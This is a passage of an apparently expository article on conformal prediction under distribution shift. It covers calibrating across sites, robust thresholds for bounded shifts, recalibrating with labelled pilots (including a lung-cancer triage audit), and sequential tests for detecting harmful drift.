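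Duchi and colleagues also tested the methods on images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically at locations that differ in lighting, camera angle, vegetation and mix of species. They removed locations with 100 images or fewer, then species that appeared in under 5 per cent of the remaining locations, leaving 57 possible labels and 219 sites with an average of 874 images each. They used 50 sites for training and calibration and the other 169 for testing, and repeated the experiment 20 times. With this many sites, the split method gave smaller sets than the jackknife, the opposite of the earlier result. The sets from both methods were still particularly large at small values of δ.

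They also compared the split method with hierarchical conformal prediction on the camera traps, choosing δ so that the split method covered at least as many test images overall. The split method gave extra control over individual sites, and its prediction sets were only slightly larger in this experiment. However, the comparison required choosing δ after seeing the coverage on the test images.

In both experiments, the new sites were chosen at random, so the sites were exchangeable by design. The results show how the methods behave when exchangeability holds, but not whether next year's camera locations will resemble the existing 219.

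### One outlying site can set the threshold for all

At small values of δ, the hardest calibration sites determine the threshold. Suppose 19 hospitals calibrate a two-label system that uses one minus the model's probability as its score. Eighteen of them have site thresholds of 0.7 or lower, and the other, which has an old scanner, has a threshold of 0.98. At δ = 0.1, q is the 18th smallest threshold, which is at most 0.7, so the system answers whenever its confidence exceeds 0.7. At δ = 0.05, q is the 19th smallest, so the system answers at every new hospital only when its confidence exceeds the old scanner's threshold of 0.98.

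A few labelled cases from the new site can show whether it is one of the hard ones. Duchi and colleagues use them to resize the scores:

1. At the new site, score the labelled cases and take a high quantile of the scores, such as the 95 per cent quantile. This is the site's scale.
2. At each calibration site, pick the same number of cases at random and compute its scale in the same way.
3. Divide the scores of each calibration site's remaining cases by its scale, and run the split method on the results.
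4. Multiply the resulting threshold by the new site's scale.

The guarantee remains exact for the new site's other cases because each site's scale comes from the same calculation, so the rescaled site thresholds are still exchangeable. A badly estimated scale makes the threshold less efficient, but it is still valid.

Suppose that 90 per cent of errors are within 100 nanomolar at a typical electrode with a scale of 150, and within 800 nanomolar at an outlying electrode with a scale of 1,200. Dividing by the scale gives both electrodes a rescaled threshold of two thirds. A new electrode with a scale of 150 then gets a threshold of 100 nanomolar instead of 800.

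Duchi and colleagues used 30 labelled measurements per electrode and 20 labelled images per camera. With so few labels, the 95 per cent quantile is the largest score, which is a noisy measure of scale. Resizing still made the intervals and sets smaller on average, while coverage stayed at the guaranteed level. For the electrodes, it helped at moderate values of α but not when α was close to zero.

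Resizing does not reduce the number of sites required. Step 3 still takes a quantile across the calibration sites, and with fewer than 1/δ − 1 of them, the threshold is infinite and remains so after the multiplication.

For the one-case guarantee, labelled cases from the new site can lower this minimum. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) give these cases part of the share that would otherwise be at infinity. The new site has only a few cases so far, while the old sites have complete samples, so the sites are not exchangeable as they stand. The method therefore removes a randomly chosen old site from the calibration set and treats the new site as if it would eventually have the same number of cases as that site. Only the cases still to come have their share placed at infinity. Half of the local cases also help adjust the model's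 predictions to the new site.

In a simulation with 20 old sites of 21 cases each, ten calibration sites were too few for hierarchical conformal prediction at α = 0.05, so every interval was infinite. With 14 or more labelled cases from the new site, the generalised method gave finite intervals. This worked because 14 cases were most of such a small site. If each site had 10,000 cases, the share at infinity would still be almost 10 per cent with 20 labels. The developer could sample 21 cases at random from each old site, but that would discard nearly all of the data.

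Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in California from census data, treating 212 local areas as sites. In each trial they drew 20 areas at random as old sites and one as the new site, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Hierarchical conformal prediction covered 98.3 per cent of incomes, but its intervals had an average width of $531,277, too wide to be useful. With 20 labelled people from the new area, the generalised method reduced the average width to $174,906 and covered 93.8 per cent. Calibrating on those 20 people alone gave an average width of $211,223, so including data from the other areas narrowed the intervals.

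### Why no method can promise coverage at each particular site

All these guarantees concern a site drawn at random. A hospital might prefer a guarantee that the threshold will cover a share 1 − α of its own cases with probability at least 1 − δ. Duchi and colleagues prove that no useful method can guarantee this for every hospital without further assumptions.

Any particular kind of hospital may be missing from the calibration data. For example, if there are 1,000 equally common kinds and the developer calibrates on ten hospitals drawn at random, most kinds will be missing.

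1. The chance that the ten include any given kind is at most 1 per cent.
2. Now imagine a second population that is identical except that the outcomes at this kind of hospital lie far outside the usual range. At least 99 per cent of the time, the calibration data look the same in both populations, and so does the resulting interval.
3. The promise has to hold in the second population too, so the interval must usually reach those distant outcomes.
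4. The outcomes can be as distant as we like, so the interval must usually be infinite.

For δ = 0.1, the theorem implies that the interval at each of the 1,000 kinds of hospital is infinite at least 70 per cent of the time. If the population is so varied that no kind ever recurs, the figure rises to 90 per cent for almost every site. The theorem applies to methods that give intervals of equal length for all cases at a site. It concerns numerical outcomes, but by the same reasoning a classifier would have to include every label.

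Duchi and colleagues show how to reach the target separately for groups of sites that the developer names in advance, such as rural hospitals and teaching hospitals, even if the groups overlap. This again requires more sites. If the groups do not overlap, each is in effect calibrated separately, so at δ = 0.1 the developer needs at least nine rural hospitals to guarantee anything about them.

### Taking the highest threshold on a known list

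The impossibility result concerns sites missing from the calibration data. If the developer knows every setting in which the system might run and has labelled cases from each, they can simply calibrate separately for each setting and use the highest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser do this for their 12 configurations for running language models, which combine three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures (a parameter that controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities).

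Each configuration's own threshold gives coverage of at least 1 − α for that configuration, and raising it to the shared threshold can only add labels to the sets. The guarantee therefore holds for each configuration separately, even if nobody knows which one is in use. However, a single configuration with too few calibration cases would make the shared threshold infinite.

On MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight models with 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Thresholds calibrated in the same configuration covered 90.2 per cent of answers on average. Thresholds from the other 11 configurations covered 63.9 per cent, and the worst covered 50.8 per cent. Pooling the calibration data from all 12 gave only 68.6 per cent, because a pooled threshold is set for average coverage across configurations and this one was harder than average.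 Across the four benchmarks in the study, the highest threshold reached the 90 per cent target for nearly every model.

How much the highest threshold enlarges the label sets depends on the configuration. In one comparison at the same precision and temperature, it gave Qwen2.5-3B sets of 1.47 labels on average, about the same as the 1.49 from matched calibration, evidently because this configuration already required a threshold near the top of the list. The sets grow more for milder configurations. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the three sites needed thresholds of 0.28, 1.28 and 2.28. At a shared threshold of 2.28, the system misses only 0.05 per cent of true labels at the easiest site, where 10 per cent would be acceptable, and it adds every wrong label that scores between 0.28 and 2.28.

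Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to shrink the sets by guessing the configuration from the model's output and using the highest threshold among the plausible configurations. They had to reserve half of the permitted error for wrong guesses, which raised all the thresholds. For the same Qwen model, the sets instead grew to 4.96 labels.

The highest threshold also comes with a guarantee for sites that are not on the list, but only if they come from the same population. With 19 calibration sites, it is the threshold that the split method chooses at δ = 0.05, so it works at a twentieth such site with probability at least 95 per cent.

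### Judging whether the new site belongs to the population

Exchangeability of sites means that the new site's place in the list does not distinguish it from the others in advance. The way hospitals join a study often violates this. The calibration hospitals may be teaching hospitals that volunteered, while the new one bought the system because it was short of specialists. The new site is also usually the latest, so if site thresholds have been rising with each installation, its threshold is likely to be among the highest.

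Sites can also come in clusters. Suppose nine calibration hospitals belong to three chains, and each chain uses one make of scanner. A new hospital from a fourth chain is not exchangeable with the nine, because hospitals resemble others in their own chain and none of the nine is in the new hospital's chain. The chain is then the right unit for calibration, and three chains cannot support any δ below 1/4.

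The methods make different assumptions about site size. Hierarchical exchangeability allows large hospitals to have different score distributions from small ones, as long as the new hospital's size comes from the same process as the sizes of the calibration hospitals. The generalised method of Mallick and colleagues assumes that a hospital's size is unrelated to its score distribution, so its guarantee does not apply if large hospitals are systematically easier or harder than small ones.

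A developer can partly check the assumption with a rank test. Before looking at the new site, the developer chooses a summary that needs no labels, such as the model's average confidence, and then computes it for every site. If the new site and the m old sites are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new site has the lowest value with probability 1/(m+1). With nine old sites, that probability is 10 per cent, so a test at the usual 5 per cent level can never reject the assumption. The test needs at least 19 old sites to be able to reject it, or 39 if unusually high values count as well as low ones.

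Passing the test is also weak evidence because, like any check without labels, it cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to diagnoses. A labelled pilot allows a direct comparison of the scores of true labels, but the number of old sites limits that comparison too. With nine old sites, a new hospital has a one-in-ten chance of scoring worse than all of them even when the assumption is true.

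## Widening the threshold to cover a limited shift

Calibrating across sites takes at least nine labelled sites at δ = 0.1, and many developers have only one or two. They can instead assume a limit on how far the new site differs from the calibration data. In robust calibration, the developer chooses a measure of distance between distributions and a radius, which is the largest distance to allow for. The developer then uses the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate at or below α at every site within that radius.

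### Two simple margins

The first margin uses total variation distance, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the sites. One such event is that the true label scores above q. If the distance is at most ε, then

error at the new site ≤ error at the calibration site + ε.

The developer can therefore run the ordinary procedure at α − ε. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, q is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives the same rule in terms of coverage. A threshold with coverage β at the calibration site has coverage of at least β − ε at the new one.

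If ε is 0.1 or more, no finite threshold guarantees coverage at α = 0.1, however many calibration cases there are. A tenth of the new site's patients could have a condition that the model always rules out, and only a set containing every label would be sure to cover them.

The second margin limits the likelihood ratio. Suppose no kind of case, meaning an input together with its true label, is more than B times as common at the new site as in the calibration data. The cases that score above q are then at most B times as common in total, so

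error at the new site ≤ B × error at the calibration site.

The developer can therefore calibrate at α/B. At α = 0.1 and B = 4, this level is 0.025, which requires at least 39 calibration cases. At α = 0.05 and B = 21, it is about 0.0024, which requires at least 419.

This rule needs only the maximum of the likelihood ratio, whereas weighting by a known ratio needs its value for every input. It also allows the relation between inputs and labels to change, as long as the ratio for each input-label pair stays below B. However, the rule is conservative, and Pournaderi notes that the error rate at the new site is typically far below the target.

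### How abstention rises with the radius

Suppose a two-label model has confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Its confidences are accurate, so 70 per cent of guesses made with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. If the score is one minus the probability, the system answers when its confidence exceeds q. For q of at least 0.5, its error rate over all inputs is (1 − q)² and its answer rate is 2(1 − q). Setting the error rate equal to a working target of a gives an answer rate of 2√a.

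The table applies this to α = 0.1, with plenty of calibration data. It assumes the new site turns out to be identical to the old one, so any abstention above 37 per cent comes from allowing for a shift that did not happen.

| Working target | Radius ε | Cap B | Fewest calibration cases | Confidence needed | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 19 | 0.78 | 55% |
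| 0.025 | 0.075 | 4 | 39 | 0.84 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 | 99 | 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 100 | 999 | 0.97 | 94% |
| 0 | 0.1 | none | none suffices | infinite threshold | 100% |

If the shift is limited by capping the likelihood ratio at B, the answer rate halves each time B quadruples, but enough data always gives a finite threshold. Abstention rises more abruptly when the limit is on total variation distance, going from 80 to 100 per cent over the last tenth of the usable range.

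That usable range is also narrow. If the total variation distance between two sites' inputs is 0.1, the best possible classifier can identify which site an input came from only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margin cannot cover any site where the unadjusted threshold would have an error rate of 2α or more, because that would require an ε of at least α.

### Limiting the average change

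A cap on the likelihood ratio depends entirely on the most extreme kind of case. An f-divergence instead averages a function f of the ratio over the calibration distribution, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) to t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and ½|t − 1| gives total variation.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, showed how to find the threshold for a given f-divergence and radius ρ:

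1. Replacing each case by its score cannot increase the divergence, so a limit on the cases is also a limit on the scores.
2. For a fixed q, the worst distribution within the radius makes all scores above q more common by one factor and all other scores less common by another. The problem therefore involves only two numbers, the error rate before the shift and the error rate after it.
3. For the chi-squared divergence, an error rate of e before the shift can become at most e + √(ρe(1 − e)).
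4. The working target is the largest e for which this worst case is at most α.

(The printed formula has 2ρ in place of ρ, which is correct if f is ½(t − 1)².) At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the working target is 0.039. It falls as ρ grows but never reaches zero, so a large enough calibration set always gives a finite threshold.

The distance that permits the lowest threshold depends on the shift. The table compares three earlier examples at α = 0.1: Pournaderi's subgroup, which grows from 0.05 to about 1 per cent of the population; the hospital where the share of patients over 70 rises from a third to four in five; and the harder site, where normally distributed scores all rise by one standard deviation. Each cell gives the true distance, then the working target and the minimum number of calibration cases.

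| Distance | Rare subgroup | More older patients | All scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01: 9%, 11 cases | 0.47: no finite threshold | 0.38: no finite threshold |
| Chi-squared | 0.2: 2.7%, 36 cases | 0.98: 0.9%, 116 cases | 1.72: 0.5%, 190 cases |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 21: 0.5%, 209 cases | 2.4: 4.2%, 23 cases | unlimited: no finite threshold |

Total variation suits a shift that changes a few cases a lot, and the cap suits one that changes many cases moderately. According to Pournaderi, the total variation margin is less cautious than the cap exactly when the distance is at most α(1 − 1/B). The chi-squared divergence gives a finite threshold in all three examples but is the least cautious choice only in the last.

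Cauchois and colleagues tested the chi-squared method on new images that other researchers had collected by closely following the procedures used to build CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary calibration covered 88 per cent of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95 per cent, and 80 per cent of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90 per cent. The robust thresholds gave higher coverage on both, and the authors say the prediction sets were not substantially larger.

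A total variation margin could not have certified either result. If coverage was on target for the original images, the distance was at least 0.07 for CIFAR-10, which is above the α of 0.05, and at least 0.1 for ImageNet, which is equal to the α used there. So even a careful attempt to reproduce a dataset can produce a shift too large for this margin.

They also tested artificial shifts in nine datasets with numerical outcomes, using a fixed chi-squared radius of 0.01 and a coverage target of 95 per cent. On five datasets, the robust method kept average coverage above the target and ordinary calibration did not. But the divergences they report for those five range from 0.02 to 3.65, all outside the radius, so the guarantee did not apply. Coverage held because the shifts were less harmful than the worst possible shifts of the same size.

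### Using the radius only for what the inputs cannot show

A single radius for the whole shift includes changes in the inputs, which the developer can estimate without labels. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) reweight the calibration cases to account for those changes. They then lower the working target to allow only for a limited change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

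In their simulations, with 50 input variables and a coverage target of 90 per cent, ordinary and weighted calibration both gave coverage below the target. Applying one radius to the whole shift often gave infinite intervals. The separate treatment gave finite intervals, with almost exactly 90 per cent coverage when the radius was correct.

The size of the KL divergences explains the difference. In the strongest shift tested, the inputs contributed 0.64 and the changed relation 0.01. Covering both requires a radius of 0.65, which lowers the working target to about 0.00006. That target needs about 17,000 calibration cases, but each run had only 1,000. A radius of 0.01, which covers the changed relation alone, allows a working target of 0.063.

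Coverage was nearly exact partly because Ai and Ren made large prediction errors 1.59 times as common, which is almost the most harmful change possible within a radius of 0.01. Most changes of that size would do less damage, and the method would then abstain more than necessary. The method also needs good estimates of the input weights, and those weights can themselves make the threshold infinite.

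### Small changes to every case

A new scanner might make every image slightly brighter, so that it never produces an image the old one could have produced. The total variation distance between the two image distributions is then 1 and the likelihood ratio is infinite, even if the model's scores barely change. Wasserstein distances reflect the small size of this shift better, because they measure how far cases must move to turn one distribution into the other.

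Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine both ideas. They allow a share ε of cases to change in any way at all, while the scores of the rest may each move by at most r. The threshold is then

q = (1 − α + ε)-quantile of the calibration scores + r.

The true label can score above this q only if the case belongs to the share ε or its score was already above the quantile before the shift. The second group is at most a share α − ε, so together the two groups make up at most α of all cases.

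With r = 0, this is the total variation margin, and it fails in the same way once ε reaches α. With ε = 0, it covers a shift in which no score moves by more than r. For the harder site, r = 1 raises the threshold from 1.28 to 2.28, exactly the value that site needs. The parameter r suits changes in lighting, texture or sensor noise, and ε suits new types of patient or wrong labels. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same threshold for safe planning.

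How much r increases abstention depends on the scale of the score. If the score is one minus the probability, adding 0.32 to a threshold of 0.68 includes every label. Aolaritei and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability, so adding r multiplies the lowest probability at which a label is included by e^(−r). For the two-label model above, with ε = 0, abstention rises from 37 per cent to 77 per cent when r = 1 and to 91 per cent when r = 2.

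They tested the method on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs with 182 possible labels. They calibrated on photographs from the same cameras as the training data and tested on photographs from new locations. Ordinary calibration missed the 90 per cent coverage target. Several combinations of r (up to 2) and ε (up to 0.02) reached it, with sets of about seven labels on average, and larger values only made the sets bigger. The average does not show how many sets had a single label, so the answer rate could be high or low. Identifying the combinations that reached the target also required labels from the new cameras, which a developer would not have in advance.

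Aolaritei and colleagues ran tests on images with a known level of artificial noise. Converting that level into r requires a limit on how fast the score can change as the image changes. An estimate of this limit gave a very loose bound, so they used a factor of 2 instead, which was enough for valid coverage in their tests. The theorem does not guarantee that this factor would work for another model.

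Other Wasserstein distances limit the average movement instead of the largest one. If scores move by w on average, at most a share w/r of them can move by more than r, so the same formula applies with ε = w/r. An average movement of 0.01 could justify r = 0.2 and ε = 0.05. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. The bound also depends on a limit on how densely scores can cluster, because a small movement can push many scores over the threshold if they lie just below it.

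Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use such a bound to train the model so that its scores shift less. On six datasets, their prediction sets were on average 37 per cent smaller than those of a worst-case method. To get these smaller sets, they accepted a coverage gap, which they report reducing to 3.2 per cent.

### Where the radius comes from

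A developer with data from several past sites could measure each site's distance from the calibration data and use the largest as the radius. This needs as many sites as calibrating across sites does, and it sets a more cautious threshold, because the distance also counts changes that make cases easier. With enough past sites, it is better to use their thresholds directly.

A developer with data from only one site can look for variation within it. Cauchois and colleagues draw random directions in the space of inputs. Along each direction, they find the band of inputs with the lowest coverage among bands that contain at least a set share of the data, such as a third. They raise the threshold until the worst band reaches the target coverage in most directions, then calculate the corresponding radius. A faster version uses regression to find a single direction in which scores tend to rise.

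If all of a site's inputs came from one such band, the likelihood ratio would be at most 3, so calibrating at α/3 would also cover that site. The search usually allows a lower threshold than calibrating at α/3 does, because a band of similar inputs rarely contains all the highest-scoring cases. But data from a new scanner may not resemble any band of the old data. Cauchois and colleagues call their approach heuristic and regard the right level of robustness as an open question.

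The third source is expert judgement, which works better for some distances than for others. A doctor can discuss whether more than 5 per cent of a hospital's patients will be of a kind missing from the calibration data, or whether any disease will be more than four times as common at the hospital as in those data. But few people could say whether a chi-squared divergence of 0.2 is plausible. Aolaritei and colleagues set the chi-squared radius in their comparisons by trial and error, and leave methods for estimating r and ε to future work.

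If the radius is too small, the guarantee weakens gradually. With total variation, the bound on the error rate rises by the amount by which the true distance exceeds ε. With a likelihood-ratio cap, the bound rises in proportion to the true maximum ratio, so a developer who assumes B = 4 at a site where the ratio reaches 8 could have an error rate of up to 2α.

### Is an unchecked radius worth stating?

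The main objection is that nobody can confirm the radius without labels from the new site. Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper limit on the radius from a small labelled sample. But a hospital with such a sample could use it to recalibrate or measure the error rate directly, which is easier than estimating a distance between distributions.

Supporters can reply that an ordinary threshold implicitly assumes a radius of zero, which is less plausible than most alternatives. Stating a larger radius gives others a specific assumption to dispute. If a developer assumes B = 4 but the new hospital is a referral centre where a rare cancer is ten times as common, its doctors can point out the error before the system is switched on.

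The developer can also avoid choosing a radius by reporting how large a shift a threshold can withstand. A threshold that misses 2 per cent of true labels at the calibration site will meet a 10 per cent target if the total variation distance is at most 0.08, the likelihood ratio is at most 5, or the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.33. Ai and Ren similarly suggest showing users the prediction sets for a series of radii. The hospital can then compare the extra abstention with the extra protection, although it still doesn't know how much protection it needs.

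This reply justifies stating the radius, but the actual shift may still exceed it. Unlabelled inputs can sometimes prove that it does. If a classifier can tell the two sites' inputs apart with 75 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.5. However, as with the hospital logo, a large distance between the inputs need not affect the predictions.

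## Recalibrating and testing with a few labelled cases from the site

A hospital that knows the true outcomes of a few dozen of its own patients can use those cases to choose a new threshold or test the old one, without having to assume a radius.

### What a labelled pilot guarantees

A labelled pilot is a small set of cases from the new hospital whose true outcomes are known. If the pilot is a random sample of the patients the system will be used on, pilot cases and later cases are exchangeable, and the usual calibration method works with the pilot as the calibration set. This holds however the hospital differs from earlier sites, because only pilot cases are used to set the threshold. A model that fits the hospital poorly usually leads to more abstention rather than lower coverage.

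At α = 0.1, nine pilot cases are enough for a finite threshold, but the coverage of that threshold has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a threshold chosen from 99 cases. A developer with data from many earlier sites can make better use of a small pilot by using it to rescale the scores, as Duchi and colleagues do.

The guarantee also depends on how the hospital collects the pilot. If it has confirmed diagnoses only for patients it sent for biopsy, the pilot contains the more suspicious cases and is not a random sample. A pilot from July may not represent patients in January, and this kind of mismatch is harder to avoid when outcomes are slow. If the outcome is death within two years, for example, the most recent survivor in the pilot arrived at least two years ago, and the hospital may have changed its scanner or its treatments since then.

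### What rare outcomes do to the promise

Even a perfectly sampled pilot can promise very little about a rare outcome. Suppose a share π of patients will die within two years. In the worst case, every true label that the prediction sets omit belongs to one of these patients, so

coverage among patients who die ≥ 1 − α/π.

At α = 0.1, this guarantees 80 per cent coverage if half of patients die, but it guarantees nothing if a tenth or fewer die.

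Classwise calibration avoids this by choosing a separate threshold for each label, but each threshold needs at least nine cases with that label. If 1 per cent of patients have the outcome, a pilot of 900 contains nine such patients on average, but the hospital needs about 1,300 patients to be 90 per cent sure of getting at least nine.

### An audit with 28 deaths

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, measured the consequences for patients with non-small-cell lung cancer. They took two models trained on 420 patients, of whom 59.8 per cent died within two years, and applied them to a second collection of 123 patients, of whom 28 (22.8 per cent) died. One model used clinical data and the other used numerical features of the scans.

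The prediction set determines what happens to each patient. If it contains only "survives", the system releases the patient without review. If it contains only "dies", the system flags the patient for urgent attention. If it contains both labels or neither, the system defers to a doctor. Li and colleagues count both flagged and deferred cases as human review because both take up a doctor's time.

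They divided the 123 patients at random into three groups, so that no label served two purposes:

1. The outcomes of 31 patients correct the predicted risks. The correction adds one constant to the log-odds of every prediction, chosen so that the average predicted risk equals the share of these patients who died.
2. The outcomes of another 31 patients set the conformal thresholds.
3. The remaining 61 patients show whom the system releases.

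They repeated this with 200 random divisions. The pooled rule uses one threshold for both labels, and the classwise rule uses a separate threshold for each label. The table gives averages at α = 0.1.

| Model | Rule | Patients reviewed | Share of deaths released | Deaths among released patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Pooled, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | none released |
| Clinical | Pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
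| Clinical | Classwise | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Scan features | Pooled, uncorrected | 47.8% | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| Scan features | Pooled, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
| Scan features | Classwise | 98.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

For the clinical model, the correction more than halved the review workload and lowered marginal coverage only from 91.7 to 91.0 per cent, but the system now released 39 per cent of the patients who went on to die. Of every 1,000 patients, about 228 would die, and the system would release about 89 of them. Coverage of 91.0 per cent means that the true label is omitted for about 90 of every 1,000 patients, so almost all the omissions were for patients who died.

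The correction is not the only possible cause, since with or without it, the model based on scan features released 41 per cent of the patients who died. The results also varied widely between divisions. For the corrected clinical model, the share of these patients released had a standard deviation of 21.5 percentage points, and it was at least 77 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of divisions.

Li and colleagues also tried a conformal method that adjusts for label shift. With the scan-feature model, it sent only 8 per cent of patients to review and released 84.5 per cent of those who died. Risk-controlling prediction sets, which are designed to limit risk with high probability, instead sent every patient to review.

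### How large the pilot must be

Most of the classwise rule's large apparent gain in safety came from infinite thresholds. With eight or fewer deaths in the calibration group, the threshold for "dies" is infinite, so every prediction set includes that label and the system cannot release anyone. A group of 31 contains about seven deaths on average, and in 77 per cent of divisions it contains eight or fewer. The overall average review rate implies that the system sent about 80 per cent of patients for review in the other 23 per cent of divisions.

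Li and colleagues calculated how many labelled patients would make this outcome unlikely at α = 0.1. The middle column is for new patients from a population with the same death rate, and the right-hand column is for a sample from the study's own 123 patients.

| Acceptable chance of an infinite threshold | Patients needed, new population | Patients needed, from the 123 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 38 |
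| 25% | 46 | 45 |
| 10% | 55 | 51 |
| 5% | 60 | 54 |
| 1% | 72 | 61 |

They then repeated the audit for the clinical model with calibration groups of different sizes, using 1,000 divisions for each.

| Calibration patients | Patients left for evaluation | Chance of an infinite threshold | Patients reviewed | Share of deaths released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 31 | 61 | 76.6% | 95.2% | 2.0% |
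| 40 | 52 | 39.6% | 88.9% | 4.8% |
| 51 | 41 | 8.6% | 84.9% | 6.8% |
| 61 | 31 | 1.0% | 85.1% | 6.6% |

With 61 calibration patients the threshold was nearly always finite, but the system still reviewed 85 per cent of patients. Li and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of deaths, which explains it at least partly. With 9 to 18 deaths, the recipe sets the threshold at the highest score among them, so it allows no missed deaths in the calibration group. The expected share of deaths released is then 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration deaths. For 14 deaths this is 6.7 per cent, close to the 6.6 per cent observed.

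The clinical model is also weak at ranking patients by risk. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died only 69 per cent of the time. A larger pilot would allow a less cautious threshold but would not improve this ranking.

A hospital using the classwise rule could skip the correction and add the 31 patients reserved for it to the calibration group. The correction adds a constant to the log-odds, which does not change the ranking of patients with the same label, so the classwise decisions stay the same.

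The study is small and retrospective. The second collection had 211 patients, but Li and colleagues excluded 67 with missing data and 21 who left follow-up before two years without a recorded death. The 200 divisions reuse the same 123 patients, so they show how much the results depend on the division but not how the rule would perform at another hospital. An evaluation group of 61 includes only about 14 patients who died. Even if the system released none of them, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of such patients it would release in future is 19 per cent.

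### Testing an old threshold before relying on it

A hospital with a threshold set elsewhere may only want to know whether the threshold works well enough. It can run the system on pilot patients without acting on the answers, then compare the answers with the true outcomes.

Suppose the hospital will accept a selective risk of at most 5 per cent. If the true risk were 5 per cent, the chance of no errors among n answered cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. So 59 answered cases without an error give a 95 per cent upper bound of 5 per cent on the selective risk. This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial calculation that also handles tests with some errors. The last two columns show how often a good threshold would pass.

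| Errors allowed | Answered cases needed | Chance of passing at 2% true risk | Chance of passing at 1% true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |

The 59-case test needs few labelled cases, but it rejects most thresholds with a true risk of 2 per cent, which is well within the limit. As with Learn then Test, only answered cases count, so a system that answers 40 per cent of inputs needs about 148 labelled patients to supply 59 answers. To show that it releases at most 5 per cent of the patients who die, the lung-cancer system would need about 260 patients, enough to include 59 deaths, and would have to release none of those 59.

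The hospital must choose the number of cases in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 59 cases, but continues to 93 after finding one error and to 124 after finding a second. A threshold with a true risk of 5 per cent would then pass at one of the three stages about 9 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

The test cases must also be separate from those used for recalibration. A threshold chosen to make few errors on the pilot will look better there than on later patients, so Li and colleagues used different patients to set and evaluate theirs. Learn then Test is an exception because its correction for multiple testing accounts for choosing the threshold on the same cases.

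### Tests that the hospital can check after every case

Sequential tests let the hospital look at the results as often as it likes. Many of them work like a bet against a hypothesis. The bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the betting goes on. The hospital can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5 per cent level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

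To test whether the selective risk has risen above 5 per cent, the hospital could multiply its wealth by 0.9 after each correct answer and by 2.9 after each wrong one. At a risk of exactly 5 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. The wealth typically reaches 20 after about 25 labelled answers if the risk is 20 per cent, and after about 300 if it is 10 per cent.

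The same idea corrects the acceptance test. The hypothesis is now that the risk is 5 per cent or more, and the hospital bets half of its wealth on each answer being correct. A correct answer multiplies the wealth by about 1.026, and an error halves it. The threshold passes when the wealth reaches 20, which takes 116 correct answers in a row, plus about 27 more for each error. This takes longer than the fixed test, but the hospital can stop as soon as the threshold passes.

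Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use sequential bounds to ask whether a model has become worse by more than a tolerated amount:

1. Use labelled cases from the old site to compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate there.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After each labelled case or batch at the new site, compute a lower confidence limit on its error rate that is valid at all times simultaneously.
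4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit from step 1 by more than the tolerance.

If the two limits can each fail with probability at most δ/2, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. By contrast, in a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary 90 per cent confidence limit was valid at any one sample size, but its false alarm rate soon exceeded 10 per cent when it was rechecked as data arrived. The two-limit method allows late labels and any bounded loss, including whether a prediction set misses the true label.

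This test ignores shifts that do little damage, unlike tests for any change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas calibrated an image classifier's prediction sets to omit the true label at most 10 per cent of the time, then added three levels of artificial fog and tolerated a rise of up to 5 points in that rate. Only the densest fog consistently reduced coverage by enough to raise an alarm. They also tested for a 10-point rise in errors on handwritten digits. Moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest change to a human eye.

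The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a recent rise in errors. If a system makes 5 per cent errors on 1,000 cases and then 15 per cent on the next 200, the average is still only 6.7 per cent. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees an average of at least 1/δ cases before one occurs.

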